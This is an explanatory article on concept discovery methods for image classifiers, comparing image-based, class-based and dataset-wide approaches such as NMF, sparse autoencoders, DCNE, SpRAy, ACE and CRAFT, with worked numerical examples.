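# Image-based and class-based concept discovery: does a neural network reuse the same concepts across inputs?

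## What does it mean to discover a concept from an image, a class or a whole dataset?

Concept discovery methods describe what a neural network computes in terms of recurring patterns that people can look at and name. A network that classifies photographs turns each one into many thousands of intermediate numbers before it gives an answer. Concept discovery methods search those numbers for patterns, such as one that appears wherever there is a wheel or one that appears wherever there is striped fur, and illustrate each pattern with the image regions that produce it most strongly. Researchers use the results to work out why a classifier made a mistake, or which patterns one network detects and another does not.

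Concept discovery can run on a single image, the images of one class, or a whole dataset, and the results may differ. Searches over cars and bicycles may each find a wheel, but the network may or may not represent both wheels as the same concept. If it reuses concepts across classes, a person could learn what each one means once and recognize it in any explanation. Otherwise, an explanation that holds for cars may mislead about bicycles.

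### Layers, channels and directions

An image classifier is made of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, a layer applies the same set of pattern detectors at every position in the image. Each detector is called a channel, and the number it produces at a position is called an activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for channel. In the classifier ResNet-50, the last such cube measures 7 by 7 positions by 2,048 channels for an image of the usual input size.

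At any one position, the values across all channels form a list of 2,048 numbers that describes the layer's response to that region. This list can be treated as a point in activation space, which has one axis per channel. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion between channels, such as two parts of one to one part of another. A single channel is also a direction, along which only one number changes.

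Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that a single coordinate of a network's activations, such as one channel, typically mixes several features that a person would keep apart. Discovery methods therefore look for directions in activation space. Here, a concept is a recurring pattern in a network's activations, and a concept vector is the direction that represents it.

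### One equation, several methods

Stack the activation vectors of many image patches into a table A, one row per patch and one column per channel. A row can come from one position of the cube, or from a small crop that the researcher enlarges and passes through the network by itself. In the notation of Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, discovery then means finding two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

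A ≈ UW

With n patches, d channels and k concepts, A has n rows and d columns. The dictionary W has k rows, each a concept vector of length d. The coefficient matrix U has n rows and k columns, and each entry gives the amount of one concept in one patch. Each patch's activation is thus represented as a weighted sum of concept vectors. To interpret a concept, one looks at the patches with the largest coefficients in its column of U.

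Many pairs of tables satisfy the equation about equally well, and the methods differ in which pairs they allow. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the main methods all minimise the same squared error under different constraints. K-means clustering assigns each patch exactly one concept, so it cannot represent a patch that contains both a wheel and part of a door. Principal component analysis (PCA) lets coefficients take either sign and requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular. It rebuilds the activations best, but it uses large positive and negative terms that cancel, and these are hard to interpret as parts of anything.

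Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) sits between the two. It solves

minimise ‖A − UW‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all entries. It needs an A without negative entries, which many layers supply because they set negative values to zero. Concepts can then only add to one another, which pushes the method towards parts: a patch is some wheel plus some door, never a wheel minus a face. The constraint costs little accuracy. On ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error for ResNet-50 of 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with K-means.

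Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a simple way to solve the problem. Start from positive guesses for U and W and then alternate two updates, multiplying and dividing entry by entry:

U ← U × (AWᵀ) / (UWWᵀ)

W ← W × (UᵀA) / (UᵀUW)

Each update multiplies the entries of U and W by non-negative factors, so they never turn negative. When UW equals A, the factors are all 1 and U and W stop changing. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one step to the next, but they could not guarantee the best possible answer. The error is convex (bowl-shaped) in U alone and in W alone but not in both together, so the procedure may settle in a local minimum that depends on the starting guess.

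A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reaches the same form by training a small second network on the activations of the first. Its encoder ψ reads an activation and outputs the coefficients, and its decoder multiplies them by the dictionary. In the version that Fel and colleagues write down, training solves

minimise ‖A − UW‖² with U = ψ(A) and at most K coefficients different from zero.

The cap on active coefficients serves the same purpose as non-negativity in NMF. Because only a few entries are active at a time, the dictionary can be very large, with more entries than there are channels. After training, the encoder computes a new patch's coefficients in a single pass, whereas NMF requires holding W fixed and solving a small least-squares problem for the new rows, as Kondapaneni and colleagues do.

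### Which rows go into the table

Nothing in the equation fixes where the rows of A come from, and that choice is what separates the three kinds of discovery.

In image-based discovery, all rows come from one image. For ResNet-50, they could be the 49 positions of a single cube. Each image gets its own dictionary, which describes that image's regions, so comparing concepts across images requires matching the dictionaries afterwards.

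In class-based discovery, the rows come from many images of one class, and the researcher repeats the fit for each class. Kondapaneni and colleagues choose these images by the network's predicted class rather than their true label, so that the concepts also cover the network's mistakes. Learning ten vectors for each of a thousand ImageNet classes produces 10,000 vectors in a layer with 2,048 channels. Some are presumably near-copies, such as a separate wheel vector for each type of vehicle, but we can't tell which ones from the separate fits.

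Dataset-wide discovery puts rows from all classes into one table and learns one dictionary for all of them. A coefficient for "wheel" therefore refers to the same vector in a car and in a bicycle. This is convenient, but it follows from the method, which uses a single list of concepts whether or not the network does anything comparable.

The choice of rows also affects which concepts a method can find. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA, which finds directions of variation, may overlook a dog's head when applied only to the dog class, because the head is present in every example. If the table also includes cats, lorries and teapots, the presence of a dog's head varies a great deal, so PCA could detect it.

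### Four patches worked by hand

In a hypothetical layer with only three channels, one responds to circular edges, one to painted metal and one to thin tubes. Two image patches come from cars and two from bicycles, and describing either class requires a "wheel" concept. The car wheel appears with some bodywork and the bicycle wheel with part of the fork, so their activations are similar but not equal.

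| Patch | Activation (circle, paint, tube) | Rebuilt per class | Rebuilt jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | (4, 2, 0) | 2 × car wheel | 4 × wheel + 2 × paint |
| Car door | (0, 3, 0) | 3 × paint | 3 × paint |
| Bicycle wheel | (4, 0, 2) | 2 × bicycle wheel | 4 × wheel + 2 × tube |
| Bicycle frame | (0, 0, 3) | 3 × tube | 3 × tube |

NMF can fit each class separately with two concept vectors. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) rebuild both car rows exactly, and (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) rebuild both bicycle rows exactly. Anyone who saw the patches would label both (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) "wheel". Their cosine similarity is 0.8, on a measure that is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A merging threshold of 0.7 would therefore count them as one concept, and a threshold of 0.9 would count them as two.

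The car fit also has other solutions with zero error. The door patch forces the paint vector to be (0, 1, 0), but the wheel vector can contain anywhere from no paint to half as much paint as circle, since the paint vector can supply the rest. One run could return (2, 1, 0) for the wheel and another (1, 0, 0). The same is true for bicycles. So two separate class fits could agree perfectly on "wheel" or only at 0.8, even with the same data and network. Every candidate here is a global minimum, so this problem differs from the local minima of Lee and Seung.

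Now put all four rows into one table and allow three vectors. The door and the frame force (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as before. The third vector has to supply the circles for both wheels. It can contain no tube, because the car wheel has none, and no paint, because the bicycle wheel has none. Only (1, 0, 0) is left. The joint fit produces one clean, shared wheel, and the paint and the fork move into the coefficients of other concepts. (That the vectors fall exactly on single channels is an accident of fitting three vectors to three channels. In a real layer they usually mix many.)

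With a fourth vector, however, the joint fit can keep both earlier wheel vectors, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), again with zero error. The shared wheel vector appeared because the dictionary had only three vectors. If the two car patches had come from a single photograph, the "class-based" fit for cars would have been image-based, with the same arithmetic.

### From a design choice to an empirical question

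The choice between shared and class-specific parts predates deep networks, and designers used to make it themselves. In the mid-2000s, many image classifiers used "visual words", made by clustering small local descriptors of image texture and treating each cluster as a word. A picture was then described by its word counts. *Object Categorization by Learned Universal Visual Dictionary* used one dictionary for all object classes and told the classes apart by their typical proportions of words. Perronnin, Dance and colleagues, in *Adapted Vocabularies for Generic Visual Categorization*, objected that a universal word for "eye" does little to separate cats from dogs. They trained a universal vocabulary, adapted every word to each class to give a cat's eye and a dog's eye, and compared how well the universal and adapted words accounted for each image. On eight kinds of scene, this classified 88.8%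 of test images correctly, against 81.4% for the universal vocabulary alone and 84.9% for separately trained class vocabularies merged into one. In support of shared vocabularies, Perronnin and Dance reported in *Fisher Kernels on Visual Vocabularies for Image Categorization* that vocabularies trained on one set of categories carried over to another with no significant loss. Torralba, Murphy and Freeman, in *Sharing visual features for multiclass and multiview object detection*, let an algorithm decide which of 21 object classes should share each feature. A traffic-sign detector trained alone picked mostly pieces of the sign, while one trained jointly with the 20 other classes picked generic arrangements of edges. With joint training, the number of features needed for a fixed accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes, rather than in proportion to the number of classes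 as it did with separate training.

Torralba and colleagues also found that joint detectors, which share features, lost their advantage over separate ones when training examples were plentiful and the number of features was not tightly limited. A deep network trains on all its classes together and has a limited number of channels, so it is plausibly under similar pressure to share features. But nobody chooses its features, so we can only find out whether it shares them by examining the trained network.

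### Four things that "shared vocabulary" can mean

Someone who says that a network has a shared vocabulary of concepts may be making any of four claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

One claim is that a concept recurs within a class. If so, a wheel vector fitted on some car photographs should also respond to wheels in other car photographs, rather than to wheels in some and wet tarmac in others. Testing this requires using images that were not used in the fit and examining more than the few patches with the highest coefficients.

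A stronger claim is that the concept recurs across classes. The evidence must be either a match between vectors found separately or a vector from a joint fit that is clearly active in several classes. The worked example shows how much both depend on the threshold and the dictionary size. When comparing two networks, Kondapaneni and colleagues also found that top images alone can mislead, because two concepts can share the same top images while their coefficients on all other images are unrelated. To expose the difference, they show the images on which the coefficient predicted from the other network's activations is most over- or underestimated. Their similarity score is a correlation over one common set of images, and such a correlation could also compare two class dictionaries from the same network.

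A concept can also be shared by some classes but not all. Torralba and colleagues illustrate this with the characters R, b and 3. R and b share the left vertical stroke, R and 3 the upper curve, and b and 3 the lower curve, but no part belongs to all three. A network could similarly reuse most of its concepts across some classes and have very few that are shared by all classes.

People may also mean that the same concepts return when they run the method again with another random seed or another sample of images. They don't always return. Squires and Ravikumar cite results in which one sparse autoencoder design recovered very different concepts from the same data when only the seed changed. Stability depends partly on the method, so its presence or absence is only weak evidence about the network. In the four-patch example, the joint fit with three vectors would have only one perfect answer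 even if the network ignored wheels when choosing a category.

The most demanding claim is that the network uses the concept in the same way each time. Even a pattern that recurs faithfully can mean different things in different places. *Supervised Dictionary Learning and Sparse Representation* (2015), a review of older dictionary methods, gives the example of a white patch, which may be part of a cloud in an outdoor scene and part of the ceiling in a kitchen. A layer could represent both with the same vector, while later layers use that vector as evidence for sky in one context and for a room in the other.

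Testing that requires removing the concept from the activation, running the rest of the network, and checking how the output changes. Looking at patches or comparing vectors is not enough. Removing the shared wheel from the two wheel patches above would leave (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). If the "car" score then falls for the first patch and the "bicycle" score falls for the second, the wheel plays a similar part in both decisions. If only the "bicycle" score falls, the network depends on the wheel vector only for bicycles, even though the vector is present in both classes.

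## How are concepts found in a single image and then matched across images?

Suppose NMF splits a photograph of a bird into ten parts, then splits a second photograph into ten parts. Each fit uses only its own image, so the part numbers don't correspond. Part 3 might be a wing in the first photograph and a branch in the second. Testing whether the network reuses a concept therefore requires a rule for deciding which parts of different images count as the same.

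Comparing the parts as pictures fails as soon as the bird faces the other way, because the wing then covers different pixels. So a matching rule needs some reference that stays fixed while the image changes. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, use the network's own neurons. Their method, Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations (DCNE), describes each part of an image by the neurons whose attribution maps resemble it. ("Neuron" here means a whole channel.)

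### One attribution map per neuron

DCNE takes its raw material from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which extends an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The older technique starts from the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons that produced it. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and feeds neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to j's total zⱼ. Neuron j's relevance Rⱼ is divided in the same proportions:

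R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

If two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 6, they receive 4 and 2. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, so the total stays constant down to the pixels. The result is one attribution map for the whole prediction.

That single map mixes everything together. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a woodpecker called the Northern flicker. The ordinary map highlights the bird's head, which leaves open whether colour or shape mattered there. CRP adds a mask to the backward pass:

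R(i←j | c) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δⱼ꜀ × Rⱼ

Here δⱼ꜀ is 1 if neuron j belongs to the chosen channel c and 0 otherwise, so only relevance that passes through that channel reaches the pixels. The sum of the resulting map's values is the channel's contribution to the class score. For the flicker, separate channels produced maps for a red spot and black eyes on the head and for dots on the body, and the dots contributed most.

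A map shows where in an image a channel contributes to the prediction, but not what concept the channel represents. To identify the concept, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which the channel had the highest relevance to the prediction, instead of the highest activation. In one network, a group of channels seemed to respond to white strokes in general when judged by activation, but the relevance scores showed that the network mainly used them for strokes in written characters, such as watermarks.

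In one experiment, separate maps helped people judge what had influenced a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image, and asked 25 people per explanation method whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, people recognized the influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. For Grad-CAM, the best of four single-map methods, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. However, participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, perhaps because it gave them so much to look at.

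### From 8,000 maps to a few clusters

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to distinguish 200 bird species, with about 82% test accuracy. For this network, CRP can produce about 8,000 maps per image. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, found that explanations with more than 32 concepts are much less useful to people. DCNE uses four steps to reduce the maps to ten per image and group them across images.

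1. **Select neurons.** NMF on all 8,000 maps would be slow. For each species, DCNE keeps the 300 neurons with the highest relevance, averaged over that species' images.
2. **Factorize each image.** It flattens the 300 maps of one image into rows of pixels and runs NMF with ten components. In this table a row stands for a neuron and a column for a pixel, so the ten dictionary entries are pictures instead of directions in activation space. Kondapaneni and colleagues call them concise attribution maps.
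3. **Compare with the neurons.** It computes the cosine similarity between each of the ten concise maps and each of the 300 neuron maps of the same image. Every concise map now has a list of 300 numbers, which can serve as its neuron profile.
4. **Cluster the profiles.** It stacks the profiles from all images of the species, which makes 600 rows for 60 images. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups rows that lie close together in dense regions and discards isolated rows as outliers. The user sets how close and how dense, and the number of clusters follows.

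A made-up example with four pixels and three neurons shows why the third step is needed. A bird faces left in image 1 and right in image 2, so its wing stripe moves from the first pixel to the last.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Map of neuron A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Map of neuron B | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Map of neuron C | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Concise map of the wing stripe | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
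| Its similarity to A, B and C | (1, 0.71, 0) | (1, 0.71, 0) |

The two wing-stripe maps have a cosine similarity of 0 when compared as pictures, but their neuron profiles are identical, so DBSCAN would put them in the same cluster.

Kondapaneni and colleagues considered two simpler tables and rejected both. A table of neuron relevances for each image would group whole photographs, so it could not separate a wing from a belly. A table of raw neuron maps would group by position, so the same wing would end up in different clusters depending on which way the bird faced.

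### The test on five bird species

To check the maps against human annotations, Kondapaneni and colleagues used 300 photographs of five bird species that people often confuse, 60 each of the Bohemian waxwing, cedar waxwing, song sparrow, white-crowned sparrow and white-throated sparrow. For each species, they took two to four distinguishing features, such as the cedar waxwing's yellow belly, from an expert identification guide. A hired annotator then marked the pixels where each feature was visible.

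The score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by a map and an expert's mask divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Each feature gets the score of its best-fitting map. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a method with more maps has more chances at a good fit, so the number of maps matters when interpreting the results.

The average scores appear in bar charts without exact values, so only the ranking is clear. The 300 neuron maps ranked first and DCNE's ten maps second, ahead of several methods that produce one map per layer. The most informative comparison is between DCNE and the ten most relevant neuron maps, since the number of maps is equal. The ten neuron maps did significantly worse on every feature of every species, because the top neurons tended to highlight the same region. On two features, the yellow belly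 and the white-crowned sparrow's striped head, DCNE also beat the full set of 300.

Some of the scores are low because the guide and DCNE divide a bird into features differently. The guide treats the two white stripes on a Bohemian waxwing's wing as one feature, while DCNE gave each stripe its own map. DCNE also merged the white-crowned sparrow's orange beak and striped crown, which the guide treats as separate features. Both kinds of mismatch lower the overlap, even if the maps accurately reflect the network's computation. Kondapaneni and colleagues also had to choose the number of components. For most species the fit improved up to about 25 and then declined, but they chose ten because people can take in only a few.

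All of these scores concern maps within single images, so they don't test the matching, for which the evidence is weaker. Kondapaneni and colleagues give two different cluster counts, at most seven in the main text and four to ten per species in the appendix. The second is more plausible because one of the white-throated sparrow's clusters is numbered 8, and the numbering starts at 0, so there must be at least nine. In each species, one or two clusters aligned well with an expert feature, such as the Bohemian waxwing's wing stripes, the cedar waxwing's yellow belly or the white-throated sparrow's black head stripes.

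Other clusters matched features that the guide describes but the team had not annotated, such as the white-throated sparrow's wing bars. For one cedar waxwing cluster, the closest description in the guide was that the birds perch at the tips of thin branches, so the network may be using the branches as well as the bird. Some of the remaining clusters had no clear meaning. The project page of Kondapaneni and colleagues shows the five most representative images from each of five clusters. They chose clusters they considered particularly easy to interpret, so these examples are clearer than a typical cluster would be.

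### What the clusters can show

Neuron profiles make two images comparable only if each neuron represents the same thing in both. In the four-pixel example, if neurons A and B respond to any thin pale line, the wing stripe in image 2 could be replaced with a pale twig at the same spot without changing any number in the table. The twig would then have the stripe's profile and join its cluster.

Achtibat and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that each channel stands for exactly one concept, although in one of their own examples the network uses a single channel for watermark lettering, a puma's whiskers and spider webs. DCNE relies on a version of this assumption. Each profile has 300 entries, so DCNE can tolerate a few ambiguous neurons, but if many of them changed meaning together, its clusters would combine different things without any warning. DCNE therefore already assumes much of the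 shared-vocabulary claim, but about neurons rather than concepts. Citing its clusters as proof of that claim would be circular.

The clusters still count as some evidence, because the clustering could have failed. If neurons changed their roles arbitrarily from image to image, the yellow belly would have a different profile in every photograph, and DBSCAN would discard most of the rows or return clusters with no common subject. The expert masks are also independent of the network, since neither the guide nor the annotator used it. When the maps in one cluster repeatedly highlight yellow bellies, a similar set of neurons marks yellow bellies in different photographs of cedar waxwings. This supports the weakest form of a shared vocabulary, that a concept recurs within a class, for the one or two clusters per species where the match is good.

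Some maps may cluster together only because they cover a large area. A map that covers the whole bird overlaps with nearly every neuron map, so its profile is high in all 300 columns whatever it depicts, and it can end up in a cluster with any other map that broad. One could test for this by shuffling the neuron labels separately in each image. Broad profiles would stay broad, but a given column would no longer refer to the same neuron in every image, so any clusters that remained could not be evidence of shared neurons. Kondapaneni and colleagues don't report such a control.

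DCNE also provides no evidence about sharing between classes, because it selects the 300 neurons separately for each species. The columns of a waxwing profile and a sparrow profile therefore refer to different lists. A fixed list of neurons would solve this problem, but the profiles would still depend on the class being explained. Achtibat and colleagues examined several channels that all respond to buttons and keys. The channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts had the opposite. So attribution maps of the same neurons can change between classes even where the neurons respond to similar things.

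### Matching by direction in activation space

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applies NMF to activations instead of attribution maps. The method works on one image or on several stacked in one table. Stacked images share the same concept vectors, so the method needs no separate matching step. Splitting a concept's column of coefficients by image and reshaping each piece into a grid gives a heat map of that concept for each image.

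The method works on very small sets of images. Collins and colleagues tested it on five groups of photographs, the smallest with only five images. They used the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. On pictures of a gymnast, a single vector covered most of her body. With two vectors, the method separated her midsection from her limbs, and with three it separated her arms from her legs. A fourth vector picked out the beam. The method also found consistent parts in pictures of the pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which is an ImageNet class.

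The heat maps are coarse because deep layers have few spatial positions. With one vector, the overlap with the main object ranged from 41% for the Taj Mahal to 65% for a group of elephants. Sharpening the edges afterwards raised these figures to 51% and 76%. The photographs in each group came from a single occasion and showed the same subjects, so matching an elephant's head across them is easier than matching heads across unrelated pictures.

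Unlike DCNE, this approach ignores the class score, so a heat map can highlight a region that had no influence on the prediction. It also works in one layer at a time, whereas DCNE combines neurons from many layers. Its advantage is that it doesn't require single neurons to be meaningful. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes the assumption behind factorizing activations as almost the reverse of CRP's: information about a concept is spread over many channels, and only their combination has a meaning.

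A weaker form of DCNE's problem remains, because the shared vector could still stand for a wing stripe in one image and a twig in another. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, including the one that *CFM* (2026) uses to list the active concepts at every patch of an image. Researchers can also test for agreement across images, rather than impose it, by fitting a vector in each image separately and measuring how similar the vectors are, as they do with local concept embeddings.

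### Matching by position

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters attribution maps instead of using neurons or directions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) make one ordinary attribution map per image, shrink all the maps to the same small size and group them with spectral clustering. This method computes a series of numbers called eigenvalues from the similarities between maps. A large gap between neighbouring eigenvalues indicates that the maps fall into well-separated groups.

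Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to study how a Fisher vector classifier, a descendant of the visual-word methods, recognised horses in PASCAL VOC, a collection of about 10,000 photographs. They found four groups. The classifier relied on horse and rider in one, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a photographer's source tag in the corner of the picture in the other two. About a fifth of the horse pictures contained this tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". In a deep network, they used SpRAy to find that the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures had become a cue for "aeroplane", which they had missed when inspecting the attribution maps for all 20 classes by eye.

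The source tag needed two groups because it sits in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted that matching by position would fail this way, splitting one feature in two when it moves. SpRAy therefore works well for artefacts with a fixed location, such as tags and borders, and poorly for parts that change position, such as wings. But it makes no assumption about what neurons represent. It clusters whole maps, so each group stands for a way of reaching a decision, which may involve several concepts.

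### Explaining one image without matching

Some image-based methods leave matching out. Explain Any Concept, by Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Explain Any Concept*, uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines objects in pictures, to cut one image into segments. It then gives each segment a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player adds to a team. For a segment c and a set S of other segments, the gain is

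u(S ∪ {c}) − u(S)

where u is the probability of the predicted class when only the listed segments are visible. The Shapley value averages this gain over the sets S, giving every size of set equal weight. Suppose a picture contains a train and a track, and the probability of "train" is 0 with both masked, 0.6 with only the train visible, 0.2 with only the track and 0.9 with both. The train adds 0.6 by itself and 0.7 when the track is already there, so its value is 0.65. The track's value is 0.25, and the two add up to 0.9.

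The number of sets doubles with every extra segment. Even with random sampling, Sun and colleagues needed more than 24 hours per image when they ran the original network on every sample. They therefore train a small substitute model for each image. It takes a list of visible segments and approximates the network's output, reusing the network's final layer. This cuts the time to about four minutes.

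Explain Any Concept tested its importance values by uncovering the segments of a masked image in order of importance and tracking the probability of the predicted class. On ImageNet, the area under this curve was 83.4%, against 76.6% for LIME, an older method that also fits a substitute model for each image, and 60.4% for CRAFT, which learns its concepts from many images. But the baselines used patches of similar colour, while Explain Any Concept used SAM's outlines, so the better segments may account for much of the difference. Six graduate students also judged 200 images and preferred Explain Any Concept's explanations in 137 of the 184 cases where at least two of three raters agreed.

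Masking part of an image can mislead when the mask resembles evidence for a class. *LCE* (2024), a study of explanations for ultrasound classifiers, reports that a classifier labelled a completely black image "benign" with 96% probability. Covering a tumour in black would therefore add evidence for "benign" as well as remove evidence against it.

 Covering a tumour in black would then add evidence for "benign" as well as removing evidence against it.

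More important for the question of shared concepts, the segments come from SAM, not from the network under study. A high value for the train segment means that the region mattered, but doesn't show whether the network represents trains with a pattern it also uses in other images. Newer tools can give segments matching names across images. *SAM 3* (2025) outlines every instance of a phrase such as "yellow school bus", and *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) scores each segment against a fixed list of named concepts using CLIP, a model that compares images with text. These names make explanations easier to compare, but SAM 3 or CLIP does the matching, and the classifier might treat two "school bus" segments quite differently.

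### What a single image preserves, and what it risks

Finding concepts one image at a time helps preserve rare features. Suppose a steering wheel is visible in only one of 100 car photographs, each divided into 49 positions, and covers four positions. It accounts for 4 of the 49 rows when that image is analyzed alone, but only 4 of 4,900 when all the images are pooled, so a method that minimizes total squared error is unlikely to assign it a concept vector in the pooled table.

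Starting with single images also keeps the information about what the network relied on in each picture. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) object in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* that class-level methods give "steering wheel" the same importance in every car picture, even when no steering wheel is visible. They instead compute a Shapley-style score for each segment in each image, taking account of neighbouring and similar segments, and average these scores only to summarise the class.

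Matching can lose the rare features again. DCNE requires at least five rows per cluster, so a feature that appears in only two or three photographs will probably end up among the outliers. Meeting the threshold also doesn't guarantee that a feature recurs across images, because each image contributes ten rows, and several redundant maps from one photograph could make up most of a small cluster.

The main risk is fitting noise, because one image supplies few rows and NMF returns as many parts as the user requests, even if the image contains fewer distinct patterns. With 49 concept vectors, NMF can rebuild a 49-position image perfectly by making every position its own concept, which reveals nothing about the network. With ten, some vectors may still capture an accident of lighting or split one object in two, and a low reconstruction error on the same image doesn't rule this out.

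## How are concepts found for one class, and for all classes at once?

Pooling the photographs of one class reduces the risk of fitting noise in a single image. For example, an odd reflection on one police van is unlikely to recur on 49 others, while tyres appear on nearly all of them. Pooling also removes the need to match parts between images of the same class, since they share one dictionary. Parts must still be matched between classes, because each class has its own dictionary.

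### From segments to ranked concepts

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which many later class-based methods were designed to improve on. ACE needs a trained classifier and a few dozen images of one class, but no labelled examples of concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network, using 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes.

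ACE first cuts each image into segments of similar colour and texture. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, their parts and simple textures, so fifty images yield 7,250 segments. It then enlarges each segment to full image size, passes it through the network by itself and records the activations in a late layer.

K-means then groups segments whose activations are close together, and ACE discards segments far from their group's centre. Asphalt appears under almost every police van, so its segments form a group. Grass that appears in only one picture does not form a group, and ACE removes it. Discarding such segments makes the groups easier to interpret but also loses rare features that image-based discovery can keep.

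ACE ranks the groups with a score from an earlier method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of a concept's examples from those of random images. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept vector v. For every image x of class k, TCAV then checks whether moving the activation a(x) slightly along v would raise the class score hₖ:

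TCAV score = share of class images with ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v > 0

The gradient ∇hₖ gives the slope of the class score in every direction of activation space. A concept vector unrelated to the class should have a TCAV score of about 0.5. TCAV counts the images in which the concept raises the class score but ignores the size of the increase, so a concept that raises the score slightly in every image ranks above one that raises it a lot in half of them.

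Some of the rankings might surprise a person. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. For "police van", the lettering mattered but the asphalt did not, so the network apparently did not use everything common in the class's images to identify it.

Thirty people took two tests of whether the groups make sense. In the first, they picked the odd one out of six images, and were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. In the second, they chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and preferred the concept 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym.

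These results show that people find the groups coherent, although ACE had already removed the segments that fit badly. The one-word answers also don't establish exactly what each concept covers. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These would be different concepts if we want to know what the network detects.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested importance separately by masking concepts in 1,000 new images. Removing the five highest-ranked concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. They also pasted segments of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. For example, stripes were enough for it to identify the zebra class without a zebra's shape.

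### When one patch contains several concepts

ACE uses K-means, which assigns each segment to only one concept. It also enlarges each segment and fills the space around it with a plain colour, producing images unlike any the network saw in training. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) adds that resizing discards scale. A distant car and a near one reach the network at the same size, so ACE would have trouble separating them even if the network can tell them apart.

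*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaces the segments with random crops. Many modern networks are trained on cropped images, so crops should distort their activations less. CRAFT takes crops from the images that the network assigns to a class, averages each crop's activations over all positions and applies NMF to the resulting table, so a crop can contain several concepts. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

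The choice of layer affects how finely the method divides a class. Towards the end of a classifier, activations of images from the same class move closer together, because the last layer only has to separate the classes. Distinct patterns can therefore merge. When a concept looks mixed, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, reads their activations in an earlier layer and runs NMF again. The new vectors are sub-concepts of the original concept, and CRAFT can repeat the step at an even earlier layer.

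CRAFT also replaces TCAV's slopes with a measure based on actually changing the coefficients. It multiplies each concept's coefficients by a random mask value between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the remaining layers to get an output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every mask except Mᵢ stays fixed. Suppose the class score is 3M₁ + M₂. Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so the first concept contributes 9/12 to a total variance of 10/12. Its index is 0.9, and the second concept's index is 0.1. If the score is M₁ × M₂ instead, each index is 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction, which a sum of separate effects would miss. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices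 lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order.

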